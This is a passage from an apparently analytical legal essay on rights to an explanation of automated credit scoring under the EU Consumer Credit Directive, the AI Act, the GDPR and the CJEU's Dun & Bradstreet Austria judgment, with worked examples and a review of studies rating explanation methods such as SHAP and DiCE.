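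The European Union's revised Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), avoids most of these questions. Article 18(8), as reproduced on the legal site Lawplayer, gives consumers rights against the lender wherever the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The processing need not be the only basis for the decision, and nobody has to show that the lender relied on it strongly. Read literally, this would cover an assessment in which a clerk types the applicant's income into a spreadsheet.

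The consumer can request "human intervention", which the directive defines as three rights:

- to obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision;
- to put their own point of view to the lender;
- to ask the lender for a review.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, calls this trigger much lower than the GDPR's and treats Article 18(8) as the central rule on explaining credit scores. The article also puts the right to an explanation into the binding text, whereas the GDPR uses those words only in its preamble. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), the directive brings GDPR rights into credit while the EU is considering loosening the GDPR's own rule.

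An explanation under the directive can also show whether the lender used data it should not have. Article 18(3), which Górski quotes, limits the assessment to relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and other economic circumstances. Social networks do not count as a source, according to a European Parliament summary. Someone whose explanation mentions their online contacts would have good reason to ask for the review.

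The wording also does not limit the rights to refusals, so a borrower who got a loan on poor terms could use them too. Asking is fairly safe, because the directive bars a lender from cancelling an existing loan or worsening its terms on the ground that it assessed the borrower incorrectly, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information.

The rights apply only on request, so they do little for people who never ask. Because this is a directive, consumers rely on the national laws that implement it, and those may differ. Guillem Izquierdo, in *Los derechos del consumidor*, welcomes the three safeguards but doubts that they will have much effect.

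The duty also falls on the lender alone. A lender that bought a score of 540 from an agency can report the number but may not know the logic behind it, which was OQ's difficulty. If the lender drew strongly on the score, the applicant can ask the agency for an explanation under the GDPR. If it did not, the lender still has to explain the logic, and will probably need a contract with the agency to get that information.

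### Does the AI Act add anything?

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has its own right to explanation. Article 86, which the European Commission publishes on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, applies when a deployer, meaning a firm that uses an AI system, takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system. Credit scoring is on the list. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right can apply even when an employee takes the decision, because the output need only be a basis for it. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

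Paragraph 3 of the same article considerably narrows this right, which applies "only to the extent that" EU law does not already provide it elsewhere. Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring at all, because the Consumer Credit Directive already gives the right. BEUC, the European consumer federation, describes the rights in different EU laws as complementary in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), but accepts in a footnote that Article 86 will not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does.

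AlgoSoc bases its case for Article 86 on decisions that are only partly automated. Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover most of these, even after the SCHUFA judgment, whereas Article 86 covers systems whose role ranges from advisory to decisive. *Déjà vu?*, an article in the *Journal of AI Law and Regulation*, likewise concludes that Article 86 complements the protection of Article 22. Both compare Article 86 with the GDPR, but in consumer credit the directive has covered partly automated assessments since November, so the strongest argument for Article 86 is much weaker there.

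Radtke takes a middle position in *Right to explanation*. He argues that the GDPR already covers the main elements of a decision, so what Article 86 adds is an explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure. He expects this to be useful where several systems interact. He also thinks that nearly every AI decision meets the GDPR's conditions because it involves personal data. That is less convincing, since the decision must also be solely automated.

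Górski's reading is probably right for most consumer loans, because an explanation of how automated processing affected the decision will usually cover the role of the AI system too. But "to the extent that" requires comparing what each law gives in a particular case. For example, a sole trader who borrows for the business cannot use the directive, because it protects only consumers. If an employee made a real decision on that loan with the help of an AI score, the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions may not apply either, which would leave Article 86. Article 86 also concerns the whole decision, which may have depended on something other than the creditworthiness assessment that the directive's explanation concerns.

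BEUC wants official guidelines on how the laws fit together. It also proposes that firms explain such decisions without being asked, and that a firm that thinks it owes no explanation must give its reasons within a short, fixed time. The consumer could then report a suspected breach of the AI Act to the authority that enforces it.

### The AI Act's new dates

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's main duties for credit scoring and other listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. These duties are in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act.

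Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the regulation did not amend it. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that duties the amendments do not address keep their old dates. On that basis, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the date given before the postponement in a consumer manual from the Austrian social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025). The manual includes a model letter for requesting an explanation.

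A lender that receives that letter now may well refuse to give an explanation. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed. A lender can argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk system to explain. The regulation also rewrote Article 111(2), the transitional rule for existing systems. If a firm put a high-risk system into service before the new date, the Act applies to the system's operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts every credit scoring system now in use from Article 86 until its design changes significantly.

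A lender could thus start using a model in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and never owe an explanation under the AI Act. The Act's preamble discusses the exemption in terms of providers and certification, so applicants have some room to argue that lawmakers did not mean to suspend a personal right as well. A court would also have to decide whether retraining a model on new data changes its design significantly, which could matter a great deal because lenders retrain their models regularly.

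### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The rule that the CJEU interpreted may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus, a separate package from the regulation that postponed the AI Act's duties. The proposal would have turned Article 22 from a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions into a list of cases in which firms may take them. Firms could also have treated an automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made it. The test for what counts as a decision would have stayed much the same, so an agency's credit score could still have qualified, but the wider contract exception would have made such decisions easier for lenders and agencies to justify.

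The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council, moved away from the proposed changes to Article 22. Their first draft was the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. The changes to the article's structure appear to be gone from that draft, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. EDRi's later article, *The Digital Omnibus*, says more firmly that the proposal to weaken Article 22 is no longer there. *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, from the news agency Agence Europe, reports that the preamble of a revised draft restates the right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions.

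Negotiations were still going on in late May, when government representatives met to discuss another draft, the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May. The Council and the European Parliament have to agree on one text before it becomes law. Until they do, the existing Article 22 and the CJEU's interpretation of it still apply.

### One refusal under every rule

Suppose the invented lender from earlier replaces its own formula with a score bought from an agency and a fixed rule of refusing anyone who scores below 600. The agency gives an applicant 540. The software marks the application "refuse", and an employee looks at the screen and clicks "confirm". The lender refuses almost everyone the rule marks for refusal.

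| Rule | Trigger | Who must explain | Does it cover this refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the agency's score | The lender draws strongly on the score | The agency | Almost certainly |
| GDPR, the lender's refusal | The refusal is solely automated | The lender | Depends on what the employee did |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The assessment involves automated processing | The lender | Yes, if the consumer asks |
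| AI Act, Article 86 | The decision is based on a high-risk AI system's output | The deployer | Probably not now, and it would add little later |

The agency's score is an automated decision because the fixed rule gives it a determining role, and the click does not change that. The applicant can ask the agency how it arrived at 540. The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment deals with how detailed the answer must be.

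Whether the lender has also taken a solely automated decision depends on whether its employee was meaningfully involved. Someone who clicks "confirm" without the authority or information to do anything else probably was not, but courts and data protection authorities have their own tests for that. Under the directive, the applicant can ask the lender for an explanation and a review either way. The lender can explain the pass mark of 600 from its own records but will need the agency's help to explain the score of 540.

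Article 86 is harder to apply. Besides the dates, it is debatable whether the agency's score comes from an "AI system", particularly if the score is based on a published points table like SCHUFA's new one. Even if it does, Article 86 covers decisions that the deployer takes. If the agency is the deployer because it runs the system, the article doesn't fit either firm, since the lender takes the decision. The CJEU closed much the same gap in the GDPR, and a court might close this one in the same way.

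Suppose instead that employees review each case and approve four in ten of the applications that the rule marks for refusal. The score no longer leads to refusal in almost all cases, so the applicant's claim against the agency becomes doubtful, and the lender's refusal is no longer solely automated. The claim against the lender under the directive does not change. Applicants cannot see how often employees depart from the rule, so they cannot tell which of these two kinds of lender has refused them. Their safest first step is to write to the lender and rely on the directive.

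## The Dun and Bradstreet Austria judgment on how deep an explanation must go

After the SCHUFA judgment, a credit agency has to explain its score if another firm draws strongly on it. The judgment left open how detailed the explanation must be and whether the person scored can check that it is true. Both questions came up in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of 27 February 2025.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

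An Austrian mobile phone company refused to sign or extend a contract costing 10 euros a month with a woman referred to in the judgment as CK. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by the agency Bisnode Austria, now Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to tell her nothing more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The agency had told CK a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but this did not let her understand how it had arrived at the score. The court gave the agency two weeks to provide the information or properly justify why it could not.

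The score suggested that CK's credit was very good, yet the phone company had decided, based on the agency's assessment, that she was not creditworthy enough to pay 10 euros a month. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), Vienna's administrative court, later concluded that the agency's information was very probably false.

The 2019 ruling was final, but the agency sent CK nothing further. She asked the City of Vienna, the authority responsible, to enforce the ruling. In January 2020 the city refused because it thought the agency had already done enough. CK challenged the refusal, and the Verwaltungsgericht Wien found that the city had exceeded its powers, since its job was to carry out the ruling, not to reassess it. The court therefore had to write the enforcement order itself.

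Under Austrian law an enforcement order must state exactly what the company has to do, and here it would also have set a penalty for each day of delay. The phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" is far from exact, so the court appointed a university professor to work out what it meant in practice.

### What the expert asked for

The professor's report arrived in February 2022. It set out the minimum that CK needed in order to follow the calculation:

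- the personal data that the agency had turned into factors, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- a mathematical formula that produces her score when someone inserts the numbers;
- the number that the agency had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same number.

The intervals matter because many scores rise in steps, as SCHUFA's points for the age of a credit card do. To understand their own points, a person also has to know at what card age the points change and what they change to, so the professor asked for the neighbouring values and the lowest and highest possible ones.

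The invented lender from earlier could meet these demands on half a page. Its formula is 500 + 2 × (income in thousands) − 2 × (percentage of card limit used) + 10 × (years of credit history). The formula has no intervals because each thousand of income and each year of credit history counts separately. The refused applicant can put their own data into the formula and get 540.

That shows the explanation is consistent, but not that the lender used this formula. Suppose the lender instead sent a letter with the formula 380 + 4 × (income in thousands), which also gives 540 for an income of 40,000. The applicant would conclude that an income of 55,000 would have reached the pass mark of 600, when the real formula gives 570. They could not discover from their own record alone that the letter was false.

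The professor therefore also asked for other people's scores. The agency was to list everyone it had scored with the same calculation rule in the six months before and the six months after CK's assessment, and to extend the period if the list had fewer than 100 people. For each person, it had to state who had commissioned the score and when and to whom it had sent the result. It then had to document all 100 calculations, or at least 25 chosen by the court, in the same way as CK's. It also had to explain every result that did not fit the formula. If doubts remained, an expert would examine the agency's systems directly.

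The chance that this check exposes a false formula depends on how often the stated formula gives the wrong score. If it is wrong for one person in twenty and the court picks 25 cases at random, the chance that at least one reveals the problem is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. With 100 cases it is over 99%. If the formula is wrong for only one person in a hundred, the chances fall to about 22% and 63%. The list would almost certainly expose an invented formula like the one above, which fails for nearly everyone. It is less likely to expose a simplified formula that gives the right result for most people.

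The names and dates matter because the agency compiles the list itself. Without them, an agency that had invented a formula could also invent 100 records to match it.

### A right to an explanation

The Verwaltungsgericht Wien put its questions to the CJEU on 11 February 2022. The CJEU suspended the case until it had decided SCHUFA, and resumed it in February 2024. Its Advocate General, an adviser whose proposed answer the judges are free to reject, published his opinion in September 2024.

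The judgment settled the old argument about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, holding that it does. Article 15 mentions only "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the CJEU compared the language versions of this phrase. The Dutch word for "meaningful" means useful, the Romanian one relevant and the Polish one significant, and the court treated these meanings as complementary. The Czech and Polish words for "logic" translate as "procedure" and "principles". The court therefore read the phrase as covering all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a company uses someone's data to reach a result.

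The CJEU relied mainly on the purpose of Article 15. People cannot effectively use their Article 22 rights to express their view on an automated decision and contest it unless they understand the reasons for it. The court therefore concluded that Article 15 gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism works and of its result. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form.

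The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful to how the decision was made. A general description of how credit scoring works would not be enough. On a natural reading, an approximation produced by software after the fact would also fall short if it describes something other than what the model did. Like Regulation B, the judgment sets no test for faithfulness.

The CJEU also ruled that a company cannot comply simply by sending a complex mathematical formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a model does not excuse a company from explaining it, so a lender whose model uses several hundred decision trees has the same duty as one whose model uses three inputs.

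The CJEU held only that communicating a complex formula is not sufficient. It did not forbid courts to order disclosure of a formula together with an explanation, so the judgment does not by itself protect agencies' formulas from disclosure. For the invented lender, the formula would probably be the best explanation available.

Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) argued in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a company does not have to disclose its algorithm, because people without technical expertise cannot understand it. The company may disclose it voluntarily if it adds an explanation. Lack of expertise is a weak reason for withholding a formula, because CK could have taken it to a statistician, just as people take contracts they cannot understand to a lawyer.

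Richard de la Tour, though, asked for more on weights than the judgment clearly requires. He wanted the company to describe its method, its criteria and how it weights them. According to the judgment, the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", but it is an unofficial summary that does not bind the court. So it is unclear whether an agency has done enough if it names income, card use and credit history without indicating which counted most.

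### Three ways to reach 600

The CJEU did suggest one kind of explanation that the Vienna court could accept. It could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. The invented applicant is 60 points short, and if only one input changes, the lender can calculate the necessary change by dividing 60 by the points for that input:

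- Income: 60 ÷ 2 = 30, so an income of 70,000 instead of 40,000.
- Card use: 60 ÷ 2 = 30, so 30% of the limit instead of 60%.
- Credit history: 60 ÷ 10 = 6, so 14 years instead of eight.

Each of these gives exactly 600. Combinations work too: an income of 50,000 with card use of 40% adds 20 and 40 points.

This kind of explanation is short and easy to understand. Unlike the American method of comparing shortfalls, it does not need a reference group, so the lender cannot change the main reason by comparing the applicant with different people. But the lender can still choose which variations to report. "You would have passed with 14 years of credit history" is true but nearly useless, because the applicant can only wait. The CJEU did not specify how many variations a company must give, or whether it must include the easiest one to achieve. It said that a national court could accept such an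 explanation, but did not require companies to give one. Researchers have since asked legal experts to rate explanations of this kind.

Counterfactuals are especially useful together with a copy of the data. If the 60% is again a mistake and the true figure is 30%, the applicant can find the wrong entry in the copy and see from the explanation that they were refused the loan because of it.

In CK's case, the agency may not know the phone company's pass mark. She would have to combine the two companies' answers to learn what would have changed the decision.

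### What the applicant can check

The Verwaltungsgericht Wien had asked whether an explanation is "meaningful" only if the person can check that it is true. Otherwise, it argued, any company could give false information and the right would be worthless. CK's own case gave practical grounds for this concern.

Richard de la Tour largely agreed. In his view, the information must be complete enough for the person to verify its accuracy and to see an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result.

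The CJEU did not adopt that requirement. It replied that people can check whether their personal data are correct, because the opening sentence of Article 15(1) gives them access to those data. This did not quite address the question, because access could show the refused applicant that the lender had recorded 60% instead of 30%, but would not help them discover that the formula in the letter, 380 + 4 × income, was invented.

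On the contradictory score, CK is entitled to see the profile the agency produced for the phone company if it differs from the one the agency gave her. The agency must also explain why the "actual" profiling gave a different result from the one it had attributed to equal weighting. This lets a person catch an agency that shows them a better score than the one it sends their phone company. It would not catch an agency that discloses the right score but gives a false account of how it calculated it.

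### Trade secrets and the authority

The CJEU also held that if a company believes the information it owes someone contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law normally denied access if it would endanger a business secret. The CJEU held that a member state cannot decide the outcome in advance, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

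The judgment takes the decision about trade secrets away from the company, which benefits applicants. Previously, an Austrian agency could claim a trade secret and cite the national rule. It must now show the information to the supervisory authority or court, which can reject the claim.

The judgment does less for verification. The Vienna court had asked whether the authority or court should also independently check that the company's information was true. The CJEU's answer mentions only the balancing of interests. An authority that has the real formula could easily compare it with the explanation, and the GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs for its tasks. But the judgment does not expressly require this comparison.

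Companies may also be able to avoid the procedure, because it applies to information that the person is in principle entitled to. If Richard de la Tour is right that the algorithm is not part of that information, an agency could argue that it does not have to submit the algorithm for balancing. An authority could still demand the algorithm under its own powers, but an applicant who relied only on the judgment would find it harder to argue that the agency must submit it.

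The Verwaltungsgericht Wien had also pointed out that if only the authority or the court sees the details, the person has to contest a decision without the information that would show what was wrong with it. In effect, they have to trust that the authority looked carefully.

### Four records and a formula

An agency has good reason to resist giving CK the professor's list. Suppose the invented lender keeps its formula secret but shows the refused applicant the data and scores of three other people. The applicant knows that the formula is linear, meaning that each input adds or subtracts a fixed number of points per unit. It has the form

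Score = a + b × income + c × card use + d × years

with four unknown numbers. Each record provides one equation, so four records are enough to find them all:

| Person | Income (thousands) | Card limit used | Years of history | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 40 | 60% | 8 | 540 |
| Anna | 50 | 60% | 8 | 560 |
| Boris | 50 | 40% | 8 | 600 |
| Carla | 50 | 40% | 12 | 640 |

Anna differs from the applicant only in earning 10,000 more, and she scores 20 points more, so b is 2. Boris uses 20 percentage points less of his card limit than Anna and scores 40 points more, so c is −2. Carla has four more years of history than Boris and scores 40 points more, so d is 10. Applying these values to the applicant's own record gives a = 540 − 80 + 120 − 80 = 500, so the applicant now has the lender's entire formula.

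Real people would differ in less convenient ways, which would only make the arithmetic longer. The four records must be independent, meaning that none can be worked out from the others. Someone exactly halfway between Anna and Boris on every input, for example, would add no new information.

Four records are enough to work out the formula but not to verify it, because some linear formula fits any four independent records exactly. The applicant needs a fifth person's record to test it. If that person has an income of 30,000, uses 20% of the limit and has five years of history, the formula predicts a score of 500 + 60 − 40 + 50 = 570. A different score would show that the lender does not use this formula.

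Alternatively, the lender could disclose its formula first, and one other record might then be enough to expose a false formula. The invented formula 380 + 4 × income predicts 580 for Anna, who actually scored 560. Either way, the applicant learns the formula. A check that anyone can repeat with ordinary arithmetic reveals what the lender wants to protect, and zero-knowledge proofs try to avoid this conflict.

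With a formula this simple, the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested also reveals the formula. If the letter gives the score, the pass mark and all three variations, the applicant can divide the missing 60 points by 30, 30 and 6 to get all the weights. Four refused applicants who compared their data and scores could also work them out without the lender's help. Secrecy is therefore a poor argument for withholding a simple linear formula, since applicants can reconstruct it from information they are separately entitled to.

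Larger scoring formulas are harder to reconstruct, but sometimes not by much. A formula that adds up points for twelve criteria with five intervals each has 12 × 4 + 1 = 49 unknowns, because one interval of each criterion can serve as the starting point. The professor's 100 records could be enough to reveal all of them. But many different models made of several hundred decision trees would give the same scores for 100 people, so the records would neither reveal the model nor come close to proving that an explanation of it was faithful.

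### Whose secret, and whose data

Agencies sell scores, and a competitor could copy a published formula without paying for the research behind it. According to Richard de la Tour's account of the Vienna case, Austria's supreme court and most Austrian legal writers regard a profiling algorithm as a trade secret. Applicants might also change their behaviour to suit a published formula without becoming any more likely to repay. These concerns are reasonable, although SCHUFA now publishes its points table and still sells the score.

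The people on the professor's list have a stronger objection. From the list, a stranger could learn who had applied for credit or a phone contract, where and when, and how the agency rated them. Richard de la Tour suggested that anonymised examples could help a person understand their own result. Such examples would hardly help anyone check this agency's calculation, because its factors included date of birth, address and sex. Nobody can recalculate the scores without those details, and records that include them are no longer anonymous. For this kind of data, only a court or an authority can reasonably do the comparison.

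The complaint from the consumer's side is that the judgment still leaves too much with intermediaries. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a European consumer law blog, reports that credit reference agencies have long refused to disclose how they weight the data and that consumers still cannot demand the weights directly. The post welcomes disclosure to an authority as a first step and considers the judgment relevant to the Consumer Credit Directive. That seems right, because the directive entitles borrowers to an explanation of the "logic" of automated processing, and a court would probably read the word in a similar way.

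The CJEU's compromise is easier to defend for complex models than for simple ones. Few applicants could use 100 documented calculations, whereas a court can appoint a professor, as the Vienna court did. But the compromise works only if authorities and courts carry out the check within a reasonable time. CK won a final judgment in 2019 and was still waiting for her explanation more than five years later.

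### What happened in Austria afterwards

The case went back to the Verwaltungsgericht Wien, which had to write the enforcement order in line with the CJEU's answers. The Vienna court seems to have published no ruling since, so it is unclear whether CK ever received an explanation or whether the agency had to submit the professor's list to the court.

On 11 March 2025, two weeks after the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade association that agencies should expect a high standard. A general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough, and the explanation had to concern the individual case. Agencies that invoked trade secrets might have to submit them to the authority, and those that failed to give people the information they were owed risked fines.

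The authority then applied the judgment to the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier. In October 2023 a man had applied through a service company for an electricity and gas contract. Within one minute he received an email welcoming him as a customer and another refusing him because of his credit rating. He said that the agency had reported a risk score of 403. Lower scores are better, and a letter from the supplier suggested that it automatically refused anyone with 400 or more. If both figures are right, a score four points lower would have got him the contract. After he complained, the agency reviewed his score by hand and improved it.

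KSV1870 had told him which variables could affect the score and that their effect could be positive, negative or neutral. It argued that the calculation method was a trade secret and that he was entitled only to the principle behind it. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) found that this was not enough, and gave the agency four weeks to explain:

- which of his data it had used and the mathematical and statistical principles by which it calculated the score;
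- how important each input was and how it influenced the result;
- how the score could affect whether he got, kept or lost a contract.

An average person had to be able to understand all of it. The supplier had to meet the same requirements.

This goes further than the judgment in one respect, because the authority expressly asked for the importance of each input. It still requires much less than the professor's list, since it leaves out the formula, the points for each factor and other people's scores. The man would learn, for example, that an old debt counted heavily against him, but he could not verify it.

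The authority also banned the agency from scoring him for automated decisions without his consent. None of the exceptions in Article 22 covered the agency, which had no contract with him and no law authorising the practice. The supplier's automated refusal was lawful, however, because the authority accepted that automation was necessary for the contract. The supplier received between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month, and the authority calculated that checking even 6,000 by hand, at half an hour each, would take 3,000 hours a month, or about 18 full-time employees.

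The Bundesverwaltungsgericht, the federal court that had ruled for CK in 2019, had suspended at least one other data protection case until the CJEU gave its judgment. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports a case in which an agency denied making any automated decisions. The court disagreed, because other companies relied substantially on the agency's scores, and found that the agency had broken Article 15.

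Agencies have had more success by disputing whether they owe an explanation at all. In one case, a mail-order company looked up a man's score in April 2019. Two years later he asked the agency for information, and the data protection authority and the Bundesverwaltungsgericht both sided with him. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht found that a poor score could lead the retailer to automatically refuse payment by instalments or invoice. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, overturned the ruling because the lower court had not established that any specific decision had affected him. Neither the possibility of such a decision nor a general finding that the agency's customers buy the score and treat it as decisive was enough.

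CK and the energy customer were clearly refused, so they would have met this requirement. But it excludes people who want to understand a poor score before they apply for a loan. It could also require online shoppers to prove a decision they did not notice, such as a shop not showing them the option to pay by invoice.

A German court has made it easier to prove that a score influenced a decision. According to the LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), if a company pays for an agency's scores, a court may presume that they strongly influenced its decision, unless the agency shows otherwise. The presumption covers only the score's influence, so a person may still have to show that there was a decision. On influence, it differs sharply from the Austrian approach and puts the burden of proof on the side more likely to have the evidence.

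Agencies that owe an explanation can try to improve an inadequate one during the proceedings. Under Austrian law, a later answer can end a case by making it pointless. In December 2025, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2025) refused to end a case this way because the data protection authority maintained that even the agency's expanded answer did not satisfy Article 15. The court would have had to decide how much explanation the agency owed before it could decide whether the case had become pointless.

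The CJEU may soon have to return to the subject. Kellner and Legath (2025) reported in *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)*, published in an Austrian banking law journal, that a court had sent the CJEU a new request for a ruling on automated credit scoring under Article 22.

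## Legal experts assess the explanations that software produces

The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied, in a form the applicant can understand. Lenders with complex models mostly depend on software such as SHAP to produce one. State and colleagues asked legal experts to assess that software's output. The study received ethics approval in March 2023, almost two years before the Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment, so the experts could rely only on the GDPR and older guidance.

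### Nine lawyers and a loan for furniture

State and colleagues contacted about thirty specialists in data protection law and automated decisions. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. In the questionnaire, the experts took the role of in-house legal consultant at a bank that was about to send its explanations to customers.

The researchers built a working model for a fictional bank by combining many decision trees. They took the records of 1,000 loans made in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, trained the model on 800 of them and tested it on the other 200. To modernise the records, they changed marks to euros and telephone ownership to electric car ownership. The model classified 81.5% of its test cases correctly. This is a modest gain over approving everyone, which would have been right about 70% of the time,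 the share of good loans in the data.

One refused customer was 32, unemployed and renting, had no current account, and wanted 1,282 euros for furniture. The software explained refusals like this one in four ways:

- Global SHAP showed how much each input mattered on average across all customers.
- Local SHAP showed how this customer's data moved the risk score from an average of 0.30 to 0.68. The bank refused anyone who did not score below 0.50.
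- DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals, listed two sets of changes that would have led to approval.
- LORE, which writes rules, gave one rule for the refusal and another for approval.

Every expert saw the global SHAP explanation and two of the other three. They rated each explanation once for a correct refusal and once for a mistaken refusal of a customer who was a good credit risk.

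| Method | Experts | Could the customer use it to contest the refusal? | Could the customer use it to check that the refusal was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | No | No |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Evenly split | Mostly no |
| DiCE | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | Equal numbers said no and were undecided | Opinions varied |

With only six experts, one person's opinion may decide a small majority, so the table does not support ranking DiCE above local SHAP with any confidence. The experts' complaints are more informative. Several found the SHAP charts hard to read and asked for plain text. The LORE rule required the customer to get "checking_account" above 0.50, a rescaled number that does not appear on bank statements. One expert thought DiCE would make customers happy because they would learn what to improve before applying again, but could not see how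 it would help anyone assess discrimination.

Most of the experts saw no conflict between the explanations and the bank's trade secrets. They found that the explanations left out which facts about the customer counted, by how much, and why the bank thought them relevant. In the interviews, two experts argued that the bank should justify the decision as well as explain how the model reached it. Another recommended layered explanations, with a short text first and more detail for those who want it.

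State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the four methods complied with the GDPR. They also found that the experts' answers hardly differed between the correct refusal and the mistaken one. The experts wanted the same information in both cases, which is sensible because a customer who asks for an explanation does not yet know whether the refusal was correct.

The study has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They recruited through their own professional network, the interviewees were mostly academics, and some of the questions were leading. No bank customers took part, so the remarks about what an average person would understand are lawyers' guesses. Since the judgment, a national court may also accept a counterfactual explanation, so an expert asked today might be more willing to call DiCE's explanations lawful, though they would be no easier to read.

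### Scoring ten methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to replace opinions of this kind with numerical scores. They took ten widely used explanation methods that work with any model and scored each from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether the explanation names only inputs that influenced the result. ChatGPT generated the first scores, and the researchers then checked them against the literature and changed every one.

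A legal expert on the team worked out which properties each article of the AI Act demands. For Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision, the team counted five. The explanation must name no irrelevant inputs and omit no relevant ones (faithfulness). It must stay stable when the data change slightly and, to a lesser degree, resist manipulation (robustness). And it must be short. A full requirement has a weight of 1 and a partial one 0.5. The overall score is the plain average of the three groups:

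score = (faithfulness + robustness + brevity) ÷ 3

DiCE, for example, gets 1 out of 5 for stability, because it can return different counterfactuals each time it runs, and 4 out of 5 for resisting manipulation. Its robustness is therefore (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) ÷ 1.5 = 0.4. Applied to five of the ten methods, the formula gives:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Score for Article 86 |
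|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors (short if-then rules) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules weighted by SHAP) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME (a simple formula fitted around one case) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranks first for the Act's rules on human oversight and technical documentation. The lawyers in the earlier study were lukewarm about it, but the two results are compatible because the lawyers were looking at the charts, while Sovrano and colleagues scored the information a method extracts from the model and deliberately left out how a lender presents it.

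The decimal scores make the ranking look more certain than it is. The order of the methods did not change when the researchers varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the marks, which are more doubtful. SHAP's perfect marks for faithfulness apply to exact Shapley values, and the paper notes that the usual approximations can be less faithful. If both marks were 3 instead of 5, SHAP would score 0.67 and fall behind Anchors. Shanklin and colleagues showed that measures of faithfulness can contradict each other, so a single mark for it depends on an unstated choice of measure. The scores are the marks divided by five, and the lowest mark is 1, so a method with none of the required properties would still score 0.2.

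Sovrano and colleagues say that a high score does not prove compliance and that the scores only compare these ten methods with one another. The scores are most useful to engineers for shortlisting methods. They matter less for consumer loans, since Article 86 probably adds little to the Consumer Credit Directive.

*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compares several fields of European and German law, including data protection and product liability. It concludes that explanations need different properties in each field and that current methods do not fully provide them, especially correctness and a statement of how certain the explanation is. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber published a follow-up systematic review in 2026. According to a blog post, SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the review finds that most of the literature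 meant to connect law and explanation methods fails to do so.

### Evidence that a refusal was wrong

Even a faithful and readable explanation may be of little use to an applicant who thinks the refusal was a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, distinguish recourse, where the applicant accepts that the refusal was right and learns how to get a different answer next time, from contesting, where the applicant argues that the refusal was wrong and should be reversed. They say research has concentrated on recourse.

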